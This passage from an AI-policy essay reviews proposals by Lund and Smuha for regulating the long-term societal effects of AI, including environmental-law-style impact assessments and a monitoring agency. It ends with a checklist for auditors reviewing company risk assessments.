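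Lund traces the gap partly to how governments divide the work. Market surveillance authorities deal with products and platform regulators with services, but nobody has a clear mandate to address long-term effects on society. She compares this with the EU's early chemicals laws, which dealt with one substance at a time and did not cover the danger of exposure to many at once.

Lund's claim is strongest for systems like the homework chatbot and weaker for large platforms. She concedes in a footnote that the Digital Services Act already names civic discourse and elections, but says it is hard to enforce because it sets no threshold at which a slow decline would trigger action. The TikTok rewards case shows that regulators can sometimes act on a design without proving that any particular video was illegal.

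Lund's evidence that such effects are large is mixed. She cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections, in which a message encouraging people to vote produced about 340,000 extra votes. This is good evidence that a small prompt can have a large total effect, but most people would consider the extra votes a benefit. She acknowledges that researchers still dispute how much filter bubbles matter. Much of her argument concerns recommendation systems, and the weak results of the eight-week persuasion experiment are a reason not to assume that chatbots work the same way.

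Lund wants regulators to treat recommendation systems and addictive design as central risks under the Digital Services Act, enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation, and get better access to company data. She does not propose a new law, but she wants any new measure to have effects that someone can monitor and verify. These steps would probably help with large platforms, but they would not address the homework chatbot unless someone was also given the job of monitoring literacy.

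### Borrowing from environmental law

Smuha goes further and proposes tools that the EU already uses against pollution. Under her first proposal, anyone planning an AI system that could damage a societal interest would have to assess the effects beforehand and publish the assessment. People could comment on public projects and some private ones. For example, if a town wanted an AI assistant to summarise council papers, residents could warn that public meetings might stop, and the council would have to consider that warning before buying the assistant.

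She also proposes an independent body, modelled on the European Environment Agency, to monitor AI's effects on society. Such a body could collect supervised essays every year or track how long legislators take to answer letters, which no single company has much reason to do. Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but points out that researchers already break it into parts and compare countries on each.

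Smuha's remaining proposal would give everyone the right to get information about AI systems that public authorities use, to take part in decisions about them, and to go to court without showing personal harm. A resident could challenge a council that skipped the assessment or broke the law, but could not win simply by arguing that the council had made a poor choice. She also suggests exploring similar rights against private companies whose services have become part of public life, with protection for trade secrets.

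She was writing about the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had none of these rights. The final act is somewhat better. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, and public bodies will have to assess effects on fundamental rights before they use many high-risk systems. The act still has no procedure for public comment and no agency to monitor AI's effects on society as a whole.

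Smuha does not claim that environmental law always works, and she warns that different societal interests may need different remedies, some of them not specific to AI. Monitoring looks like her most useful idea. Without it, people commenting on an assessment would have to rely mostly on the company's own figures, and a court could establish that an assessment existed but not whether it was good.

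### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor who applies Ganapini and Panai's criterion 11.2 will receive a risk assessment and some internal documents. To judge them, the auditor also needs the definition of the system, the data behind each finding, the page listing rejected receivers and any dissenting opinion. The most recent product change that resulted from an assessment is also worth requesting. If a company has completed ten assessments and changed nothing, its product may be excellent, but more likely nobody with authority reads the assessments.

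The auditor should also disclose who is paying for the audit. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a financial incentive to be rehired the next year.

An empty assessment usually lacks at least one of five things, and an auditor can check for them in a few minutes.

| What is missing | Empty entry | Entry that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
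| Route | "The product may affect democracy" | "Students ask when to register to vote, and some get the wrong date" |
| Baseline | "Students' writing is improving" | "Supervised essays, compared with those from similar schools without the chatbot" |
| Indicator | "We will monitor teachers' trust" | "The share of honest essays that teachers wrongly report as AI-written" |
| Named owner | "The ethics team is responsible" | "Ana Ruiz, who can halt a release" |
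| Date for review | "We keep this under review" | "1 September 2027, or before any new agent feature" |

A company can fill in all five and still be wrong. It might have tested only its most enthusiastic schools, or counted essays that students wrote with their phones on the desk. The auditor should therefore choose one row without warning, ask for the original data and recalculate the result.
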